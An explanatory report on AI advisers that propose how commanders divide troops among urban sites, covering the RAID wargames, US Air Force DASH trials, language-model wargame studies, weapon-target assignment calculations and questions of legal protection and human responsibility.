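# AI advice on which sites to protect in urban combat: responsibility and human control

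## The decision, the people who make it and the two meanings of "protected"

Armed forces are developing and have begun to field software that advises commanders during a battle. Some of it estimates where the enemy will go and proposes where to send friendly troops. In a city, such a proposal can determine which buildings get soldiers. For example, a company commander may have orders to hold four buildings but too few troops to hold them all well. The software proposes a move for each team. If he follows the proposal, three buildings get a strong guard and the fourth gets none.

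This case is based on RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), a programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2004 to 2008. RAID compared software's advice with that of human staffs in simulated street fighting. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes a mission to defend four buildings with five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers. The attackers had 20 teams of three. Some of them started closer to the buildings than the defenders did, and they could strike all four or mass against one or two. The commander usually tried to cover every building, but would "occasionally sacrifice (leave unprotected) a single building" to guard the others better.

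A commander who spreads the 18 teams over four buildings can put only four or five at each, at most 20 soldiers, while the enemy can send 60 fighters to one building. The teams formed three platoons of six, so a commander who gives up one building can put a whole platoon at each of the other three. Force allocation means dividing troops, weapons or interceptors among tasks and places in this way.

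### What an AI adviser is

An AI adviser, technically called an AI decision-support system, is software that predicts, ranks or recommends actions to a commander, who gives the order. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision support to the 1970s, when the programs relied on elaborate decision trees. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, write that such systems can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy movements, or recommend a course of action, which is a candidate plan for the commander to accept, change or reject. A system may do one or all of these.

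RAID's main job was to forecast the enemy's moves. Its forecasts required assumptions about what the friendly side would do, and Ownby and Kott treat the resulting suggestions for friendly troops as a useful by-product. The commander entered his priorities and key objectives, and the software showed its suggested moves as lines on a map. On such a map, the only sign that the plan leaves a building exposed is that no line reaches it.

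Blanchard and Bruun reserve the term "AI" for systems that use contemporary methods such as machine learning and large language models. RAID used game-theoretic techniques to search through possible moves and countermoves, so it is a borderline case at best. But the software's position between the information and the order matters more than its method in deciding who is responsible for what happens to a building, so the term "AI adviser" covers both kinds of system.

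Most military systems of this type are still in research and development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), although some have reached the field. Their tasks include generating courses of action and routing forces. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) gives one reason for building them that bears directly on the four buildings: cuts in military personnel, and the reorganisation that followed, have left forces with larger areas to cover.

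Unlike an AI advisory system, an autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun see the main difference in how each leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter may fire at once, whereas the same mistake by an advisory system causes harm only if a person acts on it. When the advice is about which building to guard, harm also depends on the enemy choosing to attack the building that the commander's order left unguarded.

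Stewart and Hinds (2023), military and legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argue in *Algorithms of war* that AI advisory systems do not "make" decisions but influence human ones directly and often significantly. The same system can also be an adviser or an autonomous weapon, depending on how its crew sets it. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target. In its automatic mode, the system engages the target itself.

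### Defended sites and legally protected objects

Soldiers and lawyers both call buildings "protected", and they mean different things by it.

A defended site is a place that a force has orders to protect, whatever its legal status. The US Army puts such places on a prioritized protection list. According to a US Army article on protection planning, staffs record each asset's location, the threats to it, the units responsible for it and why it is critical. The explanations of why assets are critical are often vague, which is a problem when a commander has to give up one asset and needs to know what each one is for.

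A legally protected object is a hospital, school, home or other object that the law of armed conflict forbids attacking unless it has lost its protection. This status comes from treaty and custom and does not depend on any soldier being nearby.

A place can have either status or both. A defence ministry with a platoon at its doors is a defended site, but probably not a legally protected object. Under the treaty test set out in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (Chatham House, 2026), a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A ministry from which officers run the war would normally meet that test. A ministry of education would start out as a civilian object, although troops fighting from its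 windows could change that.

The reverse case is a hospital in a district where no one has posted troops. No commander has orders to hold it, so a program that ranks only defended sites would omit it. It is still a civilian object, and Chatham House notes that the general rules of the law of armed conflict protect every civilian healthcare facility. Medical facilities that belong to a party to the conflict, or that such a party has recognised and authorised, have additional specific protection.

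If a commander then posts sentries at that hospital to keep it safe, it becomes a defended site and remains a legally protected object. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, ICRC edition), guarding a hospital with sentries, a picket or an escort is not an act harmful to the enemy. Article 22 of the First Geneva Convention has a similar rule.

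The guards' conduct can affect the hospital's legal protection. Chatham House counts using a hospital to store weapons, shelter able-bodied fighters or carry out military observation as acts harmful to the enemy. If the side responsible ignores a warning to stop, the hospital loses its specific protection. The study also advises against placing military objectives close to medical facilities. A commander who turns the hospital into a strongpoint, or parks armoured vehicles against its wall, may therefore make it less safe even though it is better defended. An AI adviser that recorded both kinds of protection in a single field could not show this difference.

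The treaty wording adds to the confusion by requiring parties to "respect and protect" medical units. The duty to respect includes absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking these units. The duty to protect requires parties to take whatever measures are feasible, such as keeping an access road open. The law does not specify those measures or set a number of guards, so a legal duty to protect a hospital is looser than an order to hold it.

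### Two kinds of sacrifice

A commander makes a sacrifice when he knowingly leaves a defended site exposed, or accepts damage to a legally protected object, to achieve another aim. Giving up the fourth building is a sacrifice by exposure, while shelling a mortar position beside a clinic, expecting to damage the clinic too, is a sacrifice by attack.

The difference is who does the damage. If a commander exposes a site by not keeping troops there, the enemy does the damage, whereas if he attacks, his own side does. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so it applies to shelling the mortar. Moving a platoon away from a building is not an attack, so other rules have to cover it.

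A single plan can involve both meanings of "protected". *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes the same four-building problem for a company supported by artillery or attack helicopters. The company's commander could leave one building without troops and cover it by fire from a distance, but the shells would then endanger whatever stands next to it.

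A commander who accepts a plan without noticing that nobody is going to the fourth building has exposed the building but not sacrificed it, because he did not expose it "knowingly". Any blame would then depend on whether he should have noticed and whether the display made the omission easy to see.

Most public debate concerns sacrifice by attack. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) covers a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, where witnesses spoke about the use of AI to identify targets and the shrinking time in which a person can stop a strike. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* includes reports of target-generating software in Gaza and of AI tools in the American campaign against Iran.

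Blanchard and Bruun draw a similar boundary by limiting their comparison to targeting, which they understand as the use of force against people or objects outside a party's control. That definition excludes a building that the commander holds. Yet people in the fourth building can die because of a plan in which their own side never fires.

### Why cities sharpen the choice

Sites in a city stand close together. Each game in the first RAID experiments took place within one square kilometre, so both the troops at one building and the attackers could always move to the next. The number of options grows quickly, which is one reason to want a computer's help in comparing them.

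City sites also depend on one another. In *Deciding under algorithms*, an analysis for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Geairon argues that the gravest humanitarian effects of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from prolonged disruption after the first strike. A power failure stops water pumps and hospital equipment, and damaged roads and markets cut people off from food. Geairon is writing about the attacker's decision, but the same dependence matters to the defender. If one of the four buildings is an electrical substation, a commander who leaves it empty also endangers a hospital that may not be on his list.

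Software can model some of these links by simulating how long an outage would last and which districts it would reach. Geairon cautions that wartime data rarely include improvised repairs, informal supply routes or the ways people adapt, so a forecast that looks precise can understate delayed harm. Schools are hard to model because they may serve as shelters and community centres as well as places of teaching, and the loss of those functions is difficult to quantify.

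Civilians are present throughout. Kott and Milks list markets and places of worship among the information a company commander must consider, and their simulation modelled effects on civilians caught in the fire.

Commanders also have little time. In those wargames the commander issued orders almost continuously, with lulls of two to five minutes. He typically requested a new estimate from RAID every five to 15 minutes, and the software took 30 seconds to five minutes to produce one. The games were played in a comfortable conference room, with no attempt to reproduce the physical and psychological stress of battle.

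Speed is a large part of what an adviser offers, but Stewart and Hinds point out that it can reduce understanding. Commanders and staffs come to understand a situation by working through the planning, so someone who receives a finished plan is likely to understand less of the reasoning behind it. They add that extra time gives a commander more options. For the four buildings, those might include a warning to the people inside the one he cannot hold, or an evacuation.

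### Who takes part in the decision

Blanchard and Bruun describe a decision to use force as a series of interdependent decisions by many people across a defence organisation. The same is true of a decision to leave a building unguarded.

The political authority sets the operation's aims and limits. The company commander receives its choices as a list of things to hold, which may already be more than his troops can manage. He decides how to divide the troops among them and gives the order.

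The staff gathers information, drafts the protection list and argues for or against a plan. In half of RAID's comparison games, the staff was four people, two for operations and two for intelligence. In the other half, the software replaced them. Ownby and Kott note that a commander at this level would not normally have a dedicated staff during the fighting, so a software adviser may replace nobody. But if it does replace a staff, the commander loses the people most likely to object to the plan.

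Data keepers maintain the maps, site lists and reports that the software uses. Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount* (2026) reports an example of why their work matters, given by an Indian general, Lt Gen Shinghal, who did not identify the operation. He said a system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence, but the commander held back because a civilian evacuation had just begun and was not yet in the system's data. An out-of-date entry could mislead an adviser on force allocation in the same way, for instance by showing a school as empty when displaced families had filled it overnight.

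Developers choose what the software can represent and which outcomes count as success, often long before anyone knows which city it will be used for. Operators run it and pass on the commander's orders. In the RAID games, four or five operators turned his spoken commands into instructions for the simulated troops. In a real company, platoon and team leaders would carry out the orders, and they may be the first to see that the fourth building is full of people.

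Because so many people are involved, who answers for the choice is an open question. Geairon and Shinghal both hold that responsibility stays with human beings and not the machine, but this leaves open which people are responsible, and for what share. It is also unclear what oversight suits this kind of decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Military Times reports. She was talking about strikes, where the person giving approval at least sees the target. A commander who approves a force allocation sees where his troops will go, but he may have to work out for himself which building will be left without them.

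## What tests of battlefield advisers have measured

How far a commander should rely on software that proposes leaving a building unguarded depends partly on how such software has performed. The fullest published test in urban defence is still that of RAID. Its researchers compared it with a human staff in two experiments in 2005 and later ran trials with less complete information. The US Air Force and researchers working with language models have recently tested newer software, but on different problems.

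### How RAID produced its advice

RAID worked from models prepared by its developers and from reports that arrived during the battle. The models covered the terrain, down to the doors, windows and floors of buildings, as well as the range and lethality of weapons and the tactics each side might use. The reports gave the strength, position and movement of both forces. Ownby and Kott explain that RAID needed these reports in a machine-readable format and could not use spoken or written ones. Someone would have had to enter a platoon leader's radio report in that format before RAID could use it.

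An adversary module then forecast what the enemy would do. One part estimated the mood and aims of each enemy team with a Bayesian belief network, a model that revises the probability of each state of mind as the team acts. The other part searched through moves and countermoves for both sides to predict the enemy's likely movements and suggest moves for the friendly teams. Ownby and Kott put the complexity of these games at 10 to the power of 10,700, too high to check every sequence, so the search used a small set of general rules to narrow the options.

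The module could present the enemy's most likely plan and most dangerous plan, each with an estimate of its likelihood. A commander who is about to leave a building empty needs both, because the most likely plan may involve no attack on that building while the most dangerous one begins with an attack on it.

RAID also had a separate module for detecting feints, decoys and hidden troops. In the 2005 games, both sides could see every team on the map, so the module looked only for feints. The enemy players attempted nine, of which RAID identified four and the human staff three. Missing a feint matters when defending several buildings, because the feint can draw guards to the wrong one.

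### The comparison with a human staff

The researchers ran the games in pairs, with the same mission, starting positions and commander in both games of a pair. The commander had RAID in one game and the four-person staff in the other. The researchers left several days between the two games and varied their order, to limit what the commander could gain from having seen the problem before. The commander knew whether a staff or a computer was advising him, but the enemy players did not know and could not tell afterwards.

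Defending the four buildings was one of several missions. In others, the commander had to attack a target or withdraw his troops to a rally point. Ownby and Kott do not report a separate score for defending buildings, so the overall results are only indirect evidence about that task.

Commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott reported a statistical significance of 81% for this result.

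Neither figure is strong evidence that RAID was better than the staff. If the two were equally good, RAID would still come out ahead in 11 or more of 18 pairs about 24% of the time by chance (a one-sided sign test). It would have needed 13 pairs to meet the usual 5% threshold. For the average scores, if the 10 points describe the spread of the differences within pairs, a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.18. That is close to the 0.19 implied by a significance of 81%, which is below the 95% researchers usually look for.

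The programme's stated goal was for a small staff with RAID to match, not beat, the score of a large staff without it. Software that matched four experienced people would be useful to a company commander, who normally fights without them. The results are compatible with equal performance, but 18 pairs are too few to rule out that RAID's advice was somewhat worse.

The evidence for RAID's forecasts is stronger. In 2005, the staff's predictions of where enemy teams would go were off by about twice the distance that RAID's were. RAID also identified demoralised or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did, although the staff generally found the same ones.

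The later trials were harder, because the commander began with information on only 20–25% of the enemy force. To measure the error in an estimate, Kott and Milks imagined a circle around each enemy position estimated by the software or the staff, and widened the circles until half of the enemy's true positions fell inside. The radius at that point was the error. It was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for 60% of the staff's. About a third of RAID's estimates had an error of 50 metres or less, compared with a tenth of the staff's.

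This measure leaves out the half of the enemy outside the circles. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to contain 60% of the positions could lead to significantly different conclusions. The missing half could be decisive for a commander with four buildings to hold. The software could score well without locating ten of the 20 enemy teams, and those ten teams have 30 fighters, more than the 24 soldiers in one of his platoons.

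Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, review the programme and report that battle scores rose as errors in forecasting enemy locations fell. This does not prove that better forecasts caused the higher scores, since a predictable enemy is easier both to locate and to beat. Kott and colleagues attribute the staff's larger errors mainly to staff members relying on what they had learned about how such an enemy fights and discounting evidence that this one was behaving differently.

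Staffs that conferred more had a less accurate picture of the enemy, possibly because discussion took up their attention. So a commander who replaces his staff with software may lose less accuracy than expected. He would also lose people who might object to his plan, which the accuracy scores do not measure.

The US Army later tried RAID with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used it from a command vehicle. Kott and Milks describe the setup but report no scores from the trial.

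### The commander's part in the RAID games

In the 2005 games, a commander using RAID had to follow its general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. The rule made sense, because a commander who ignored the software would have taught the researchers little about it. But it means the scores measure how well the software's plans worked when an officer carried them out, not how well an officer exercises judgement with the software's help. The scores also cannot show whether the officer would have caught a bad recommendation.

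The rule could also account for part of any difference in scores, because Ownby and Kott mention no similar requirement to follow the human staff's advice. They write that the commander could alter his course of action at will, which seems to conflict with the rule, and they do not report how often anyone departed from RAID's advice.

The score combined progress towards the objective, enemy killed, and the avoidance of friendly losses and collateral casualties. It did not depend on the commander's own view of success. When the mission was to defend buildings, the score depended heavily on how quickly troops were in place and how little fire the buildings received. Each measure had a weight that determined how much it counted relative to the others. The researchers tuned the weights to the type of mission and had operational experts review them, though Ownby and Kott do not say when the weights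 became final.

The weights in effect set how much damage to a building is worth one soldier's life. In the games, the people who ran the test chose the weights, and the officer giving the orders had to work with them. If developers likewise set the weights for an adviser used in the field, an inquiry into the commander's order alone will miss part of the decision.

Ownby and Kott's paper mentions in only one sentence that commanders sometimes gave up a building. It does not say whether this happened with RAID or with the staff, whose idea it was, or what happened to the building. Given the rule about following advice, a commander who abandoned a building in a RAID game may have been following the software's suggestion, or he may have been deciding a detail that the software had not specified.

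In the later trials, the researchers logged RAID's estimates, the staff's discussions, the commander's orders and events on the battlefield. If such a log also includes every suggested move, a reviewer can compare the suggestions with the orders to see whether the proposal to leave a building came before the decision to leave.

In one episode, a commander left his flank exposed because of a forecast. RAID identified an enemy team there as "cowardly", so he kept moving towards his objective without reinforcing the flank. The forecast was right, and the team never attacked. However, the researchers had told certain enemy teams to act out particular emotions, which gave RAID recognisable behaviour to detect. A real enemy might act timidly so that a commander leaves a flank, or a building, undefended.

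### Speed and viability in the Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The trials deal mainly with air operations, but they test current software on giving a commander options, a task that RAID also performed.

In the second trial, in July 2025, software from six companies and from a team of Air Force engineers ranked the weapons available for each target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the programme's director, Col. John Ohlund, as saying the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people, with similar error rates. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction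 would have raised this above 90%.

No commander can read 300 options for each problem. If 30% were invalid, he would depend on the software's ranking to keep those 90 away from the top of the list.

Accounts of the same trial differ widely on speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that the software took 10 seconds and a person took 16 minutes, making the software about 96 times faster, while Breaking Defense (2025) reports about 400 times. These numbers presumably measure different things. Both outlets report that Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the programme, warned that some of the software's plans would not work. For example, some proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather.

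The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans up to 90% faster than people, and that the best of it reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the standard.

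The 97% score belongs to the best of the tools, while the 48% describes the human participants in general, so the two are not directly comparable. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company that scored 97% had reworked the spreadsheets and written briefings so that its software could process them. The human participants had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, using unfamiliar data. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

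An infantry officer defending buildings with his own company would find the task more familiar than that airman did. But battles also produce unfamiliar problems, and under pressure people in the trial forgot or misremembered parts of their 20-page briefing, while the best software retained all of it. The result is therefore good evidence that software can help an overloaded staff with an unfamiliar problem, but weaker evidence that it would plan better than officers who know their job.

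It is also unclear who judged the plans and by what standard. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated them, but Henley does not identify the judges, explain what counted as a viable plan or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

The US Army handled this better in an older trial of CADET, a brigade planning tool that preceded RAID. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe how nine officers, from majors to colonels, graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether a person or the tool had written them. The officers gave each plan one mark out of 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, with 5 meaning the typical quality of current practice. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of about 2. A plan took about 0.4 person-hours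 with CADET and 16 without it.

Even blind grading by qualified officers has limits. CADET's plans seemed to the judges to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead, but Kott and Ownby call this largely an illusion. The software worked backwards from the key events to fill in the details of a battle that a person had already outlined, and did not look ahead. RAID's researchers avoided this problem by having commanders fight the plans out against a live opponent. The DASH ratings, as published, seem closer to CADET's marks than to RAID's results.

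A plan can also count as viable because the troops reach their positions in time with the right weapons, yet still leave the fourth building without guards. In a Department of War account of the second trial, Ohlund said he wanted the next experiment to show the risks, gains and losses of different options. A commander who has to give something up needs that information, but the results Henley reports from the third trial are about speed and viability.

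In July 2026, DefenseScoop reported that analysis of a follow-on experiment held in May was still under way. It quoted Ohlund as saying that early trends again showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, from September 2026, covers a round in which researchers also collected data on operators' workload.

### Language models as military advisers

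RAID searched for moves on a map. A language model produces text, so an officer can question it in ordinary words and ask it to justify an option. Tests of language-model advisers have mostly compared their answers with what experts do or prefer.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so a model could differ from the experts without being wrong. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

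The study's briefing listed three priorities in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to a carrier strike group and avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers ran the models with and without this list, and found that it made all three readier to use force. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. The other two did not, but they chose less often to hold fire unless fired upon. A commander who tells an AI adviser which of several buildings matters most would need to check what else that instruction changes.

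Lamparth and colleagues also had the models simulate each team's discussion, and found that these discussions lacked quality and kept up a "farcical harmony". Making the simulated players extreme characters, such as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the outcome. Models like these would be a poor substitute for a staff officer who objects to abandoning a building, even if the software presented its advice as the result of a debate.

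In a much smaller test from October 2026, reported in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers could not use classified documents, so the system drew on one chapter of a published 1985 manual of fighter tactics. For a question about the main advantage of flying as a section instead of alone, two models averaged 4.67 and the third 4.00, a difference of only two rating points in total across the three pilots. That question also has a textbook answer, unlike a commander's choice between buildings.

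Neither kind of measurement can establish whether advice complies with the law of armed conflict, because experts may choose an unlawful action and a pilot may rate one as tactically sound. A proper test would include cases in which the quickest way to stop the enemy is unlawful, such as shelling a crowded market to hit a single team, and lawyers would have to agree on the answers beforehand. To test advice on force allocation, it would also need cases in which no one fires, such as a plan that moves the last guards away from a building full of civilians without warning them.

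### The untested choice between sites

None of the scores from RAID, CADET, DASH or the two language-model studies measures how good a choice between sites was. RAID's came closest, because a commander lost points when the buildings he was defending came under fire. But the outcome of one game is weak evidence of how good a choice was. If the enemy attacks an unguarded school in one game out of five, a commander who leaves it unguarded will do well in four games and badly in the fifth, whether or not he weighed the alternatives.

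The 2005 games also made the choice easier than it would be in a real battle. The commander could see every enemy team, so he could leave a building empty while no team was near it. Ownby and Kott mention no difference in importance among the four buildings, so the commander apparently had to judge where the attack would come but not whether a ministry mattered more than a clinic.

Researchers could test the choice directly in the same kind of simulation. They could replay one starting position many times, leaving each of the four buildings unguarded in turn and then guarding all four, and record the damage and casualties at each building. This would be slow with live players, who would also soon learn the scenario. The later RAID trials ran two or three games a day, and at that pace 20 replays of each of the five options would take 33 to 50 days.

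The replays would show the average loss from abandoning each building, but not which losses are acceptable. To settle that, the commander or his superiors would have to state before the first game how much each site matters and why. The researchers could then check whether the adviser's proposals followed those priorities and whether the commander noticed when they did not.

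## How an adviser arrives at leaving a site exposed

An AI adviser can propose leaving a building unguarded without being told to abandon one. It can arrive at this by calculating from how much each building matters, how well it would hold with a given number of guards, and where the enemy is likely to attack. Operations researchers have studied this kind of calculation since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem, mostly for missiles and the interceptors that shoot them down. RAID used a different method, but any program that ranks plans by a total score has to weigh protecting one site against protecting another in the same way.

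### The assignment problem

Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies*, describe the version of the problem that fits defended sites. An enemy launches weapons, each aimed at one of several assets. The defender has a limited number of interceptors and gives each asset a value, or weight. The assets may be military installations, command posts, harbours or population centres, so the defender has to value all of them on a single scale.

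The defender looks for the plan that saves the most value on average. If w is the weight of a site and S is its chance of surviving under the plan, the defender chooses the plan that maximises

w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₖSₖ

without using more interceptors than he has.

Each survival chance needs a calculation of its own. Suppose an interceptor stops its attacker with chance p, and an attacker that gets through destroys the site with chance π. An attacker facing x interceptors gets past all of them with chance (1 − p)ˣ, so it destroys the site with chance π(1 − p)ˣ. A site under attack from n weapons survives only if every one of them fails:

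S = [1 − π(1 − p)ˣ]ⁿ

For example, if p is 0.8, π is 1 and there are two interceptors for each attacker, each attacker has a 96% chance of failing. If ten attack the site, its chance of surviving is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. The full formula also allows p and π to vary between attackers.

In an invented example, twelve teams guard four buildings of equal weight. A building under attack has a survival chance of 0 with no teams, 0.5 with three and 0.8 with four. If the enemy attacks all four buildings, placing three teams at each saves an average of 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 buildings. Placing four teams at each of three buildings and none at the fourth saves an average of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Of these two plans, the software would propose the second, which leaves one building unguarded even though it counts as much as the others.

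There are 455 ways to divide 12 identical teams among four buildings, and a full comparison would need a survival chance for every number of teams from none to 12. The calculation would still be quick. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) reports that an ordinary laptop took less than a fifth of a second to find a close approximation to the best assignment of 65 weapons of three types to 14 targets. People are likely to take much longer to agree on the inputs.

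### Why concentrating troops can save more

Suppose four buildings have three teams each, and the three teams at one building move to the other three, one to each. The building they leave loses its 0.5 chance of being saved, while each of the others gains 0.3, or 0.9 in total, so the move saves 0.4 more of a building on average. The move helps because the fourth team at a building adds 0.3, while the first three add an average of about 0.17 each. This could happen if a building has four entrances, since three teams would leave one open.

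The result depends on how much the fourth team adds. Strongly guarding three buildings saves more on average than the equal split only if four teams have a better than two-thirds chance of holding a building. If that chance were 0.65 instead of 0.8, this would save an average of 1.95 buildings, and the equal split would be slightly better.

Hosein and Athans found the same pattern in missile defence. In their standard case, ten weapons attack each of ten equal sites, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and any weapon that gets through destroys its site. By their formula, a site has an 11% chance of surviving with one interceptor per attacker, 66% with two and 92% with three. The second ten interceptors at a site therefore improve its chance of surviving more than the first ten or the third ten do. A thin defence achieves little because at least one attacker will probably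 get through.

A defender with 100 interceptors against those 100 attackers would save about one site by assigning one interceptor to each attacker. He would save 3.3 sites by assigning two to each attacker at five sites and none to the other five. Hosein and Athans call this preferential defence, in which the defender decides which assets to defend and which to leave "completely undefended".

The best plan can also change abruptly. When 12 weapons attack each site and the defender has two interceptors per attacker, their method defends all ten sites. With 13 weapons per site and the same ratio of interceptors, it fully defends six sites, defends a seventh more thinly and leaves three undefended. By their formula, this plan saves 5.99 sites on average, while defending all ten would save 5.88.

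The software would recommend abandoning three sites to gain about a tenth of a site. Errors in the estimates could easily outweigh that gain. A commander who sees only the top-ranked plan would not know that a plan that defends every site scored almost as well. For this kind of decision, an adviser should show its first choice, the best plan that defends every site, and the difference between their scores.

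Preferential defence also requires the defender to know where each weapon is heading. Hosein and Athans write that without that knowledge, the best he can do is shoot down as many of the most dangerous weapons as possible, whichever site they threaten. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path, but a team of fighters can turn at the next corner, so an adviser for street fighting has to rely on a forecast of where the team will go.

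### Changing the enemy forecast

So far, the enemy in the example has attacked all four buildings. Suppose he attacks only the unguarded one. Splitting the guards equally would have lost half a building on average, whereas leaving that building unguarded loses all of it.

Let q be the chance that the enemy attacks all four buildings, and 1 − q the chance that he attacks only the exposed one. The sacrifice saves 0.4 more than the equal split if he attacks all four and 0.5 less if he attacks only the exposed one. It saves more on average if 0.4q is greater than 0.5(1 − q), so q must exceed 5/9, or about 56%. The software therefore recommends giving up a building if the forecast chance of an attack on all four is 60%, but guarding them all if it is 50%. Forecasts of an enemy's intentions in a city are unlikely to be accurate to within ten percentage points.

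Norkin's model handles this uncertainty similarly, by listing possible attacks, giving each a probability and minimising the average loss across the list. The probabilities stay the same whichever plan the defender picks, which is a weakness when the enemy can watch the defenders. An enemy who intended to attack all four buildings may instead attack only the one they see the guards leave. The staff may have been right to put q at 70% before the move, but the move could push it below 56%.

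Secrecy therefore matters a great deal. Even against an attack on a single building, leaving one building unguarded is the better plan as long as the enemy does not know which one it is. If he chooses at random, he finds the unguarded building a quarter of the time and a strongly guarded one otherwise, so the plan loses 0.4 of a building on average. Splitting the guards equally loses 0.5.

*Preferential Strategies*, an early work on missile defence, states that uneven strategies are preferable to uniform ones only under certain assumptions, including some about what the attacker and defender know. *Robust preallocated preferential defense* assumes that the attacker knows how many interceptors the defender has but not which targets they protect. An attacker can observe guards on a city street much more easily than the assignment of interceptors, so results from missile defence may not hold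 for guards.

That second report also describes a way to rely less on the forecast. The defender looks for a strategy that works well across a wide range of attack sizes, even if it is not the best for any of them. A commander could apply a similar idea to the four buildings by comparing how far each plan might fall short of the other. The equal split falls short by 0.4 if the enemy attacks all four, and the sacrifice falls short by 0.5 if he attacks only the exposed building. A commander who wants to minimize the largest possible shortfall would choose the equal split without estimating q.

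Timing also changes the calculation. In *Preferential Defense Strategies*, the defender fires all his interceptors at once, while *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, by Hosein and Athans, considers a defender who acts in stages. Troops can do something similar by running to the next building. If neighbouring teams could give the exposed building a 0.2 chance of surviving when it alone was attacked, leaving it empty would be worthwhile once q exceeded 3/7, or about 43%. An adviser that left out reinforcement would leave buildings empty too rarely, and one that assumed the streets would stay open might do so too often.

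### Changing the weight of a hospital

If one of the four buildings is a hospital with weight w, the others keep a weight of 1, and the attack is again on all four, then leaving the hospital unprotected saves 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Leaving one of the others unprotected saves 1.6 + 0.8w, and the equal split saves 1.5 + 0.5w. Both are less than 2.4 whenever w is below 1, so the software then proposes leaving the hospital unprotected.

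Giving the hospital a weight of 0.99 produces the same plan as giving it a weight of 0.1. The software has to leave one building entirely unprotected, and it picks the one with the lowest weight, however small the difference. The person who entered 0.99 may have meant that the hospital matters almost as much as the other buildings, but the plan gives it no protection. If all four weights equal 1, the buildings tie, and something arbitrary, such as their order in the database, may determine which one the software leaves out.

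A hospital's weight could be low if it measures usefulness in the battle and high if it measures how many people would die without the hospital. A commander who sees only the figure 0.6 cannot tell which it measures. If the staff also lowered the weight because they thought an attack on the hospital unlikely, and the software then applied its own forecast, the calculation would count the likelihood of attack twice.

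### Changing the objective

The software has so far maximised the average value saved, but a commander could reasonably want to maximise the survival chance of the worst-protected building instead. The equal split gives every building a chance of 0.5, while the sacrifice gives the fourth building none. With that goal, the software would propose guarding all four equally, even though the survival chances, the weights and the forecast had not changed.

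When the relative value of the sites is hard to estimate, Norkin suggests that the defender instead maximise the chance of defeating every attacker, which requires no weights. In the four-building example, this means maximising the chance that all four buildings survive. The following table compares the two plans when the enemy attacks all four, assuming that each building's fate is independent of the others.

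| What the software measures | Three teams at each building | Four teams at three buildings, none at the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of buildings saved | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Survival chance of the worst-protected building | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that all four survive | 6% | 0% |
| Chance that at least three survive | 31% | 51% |

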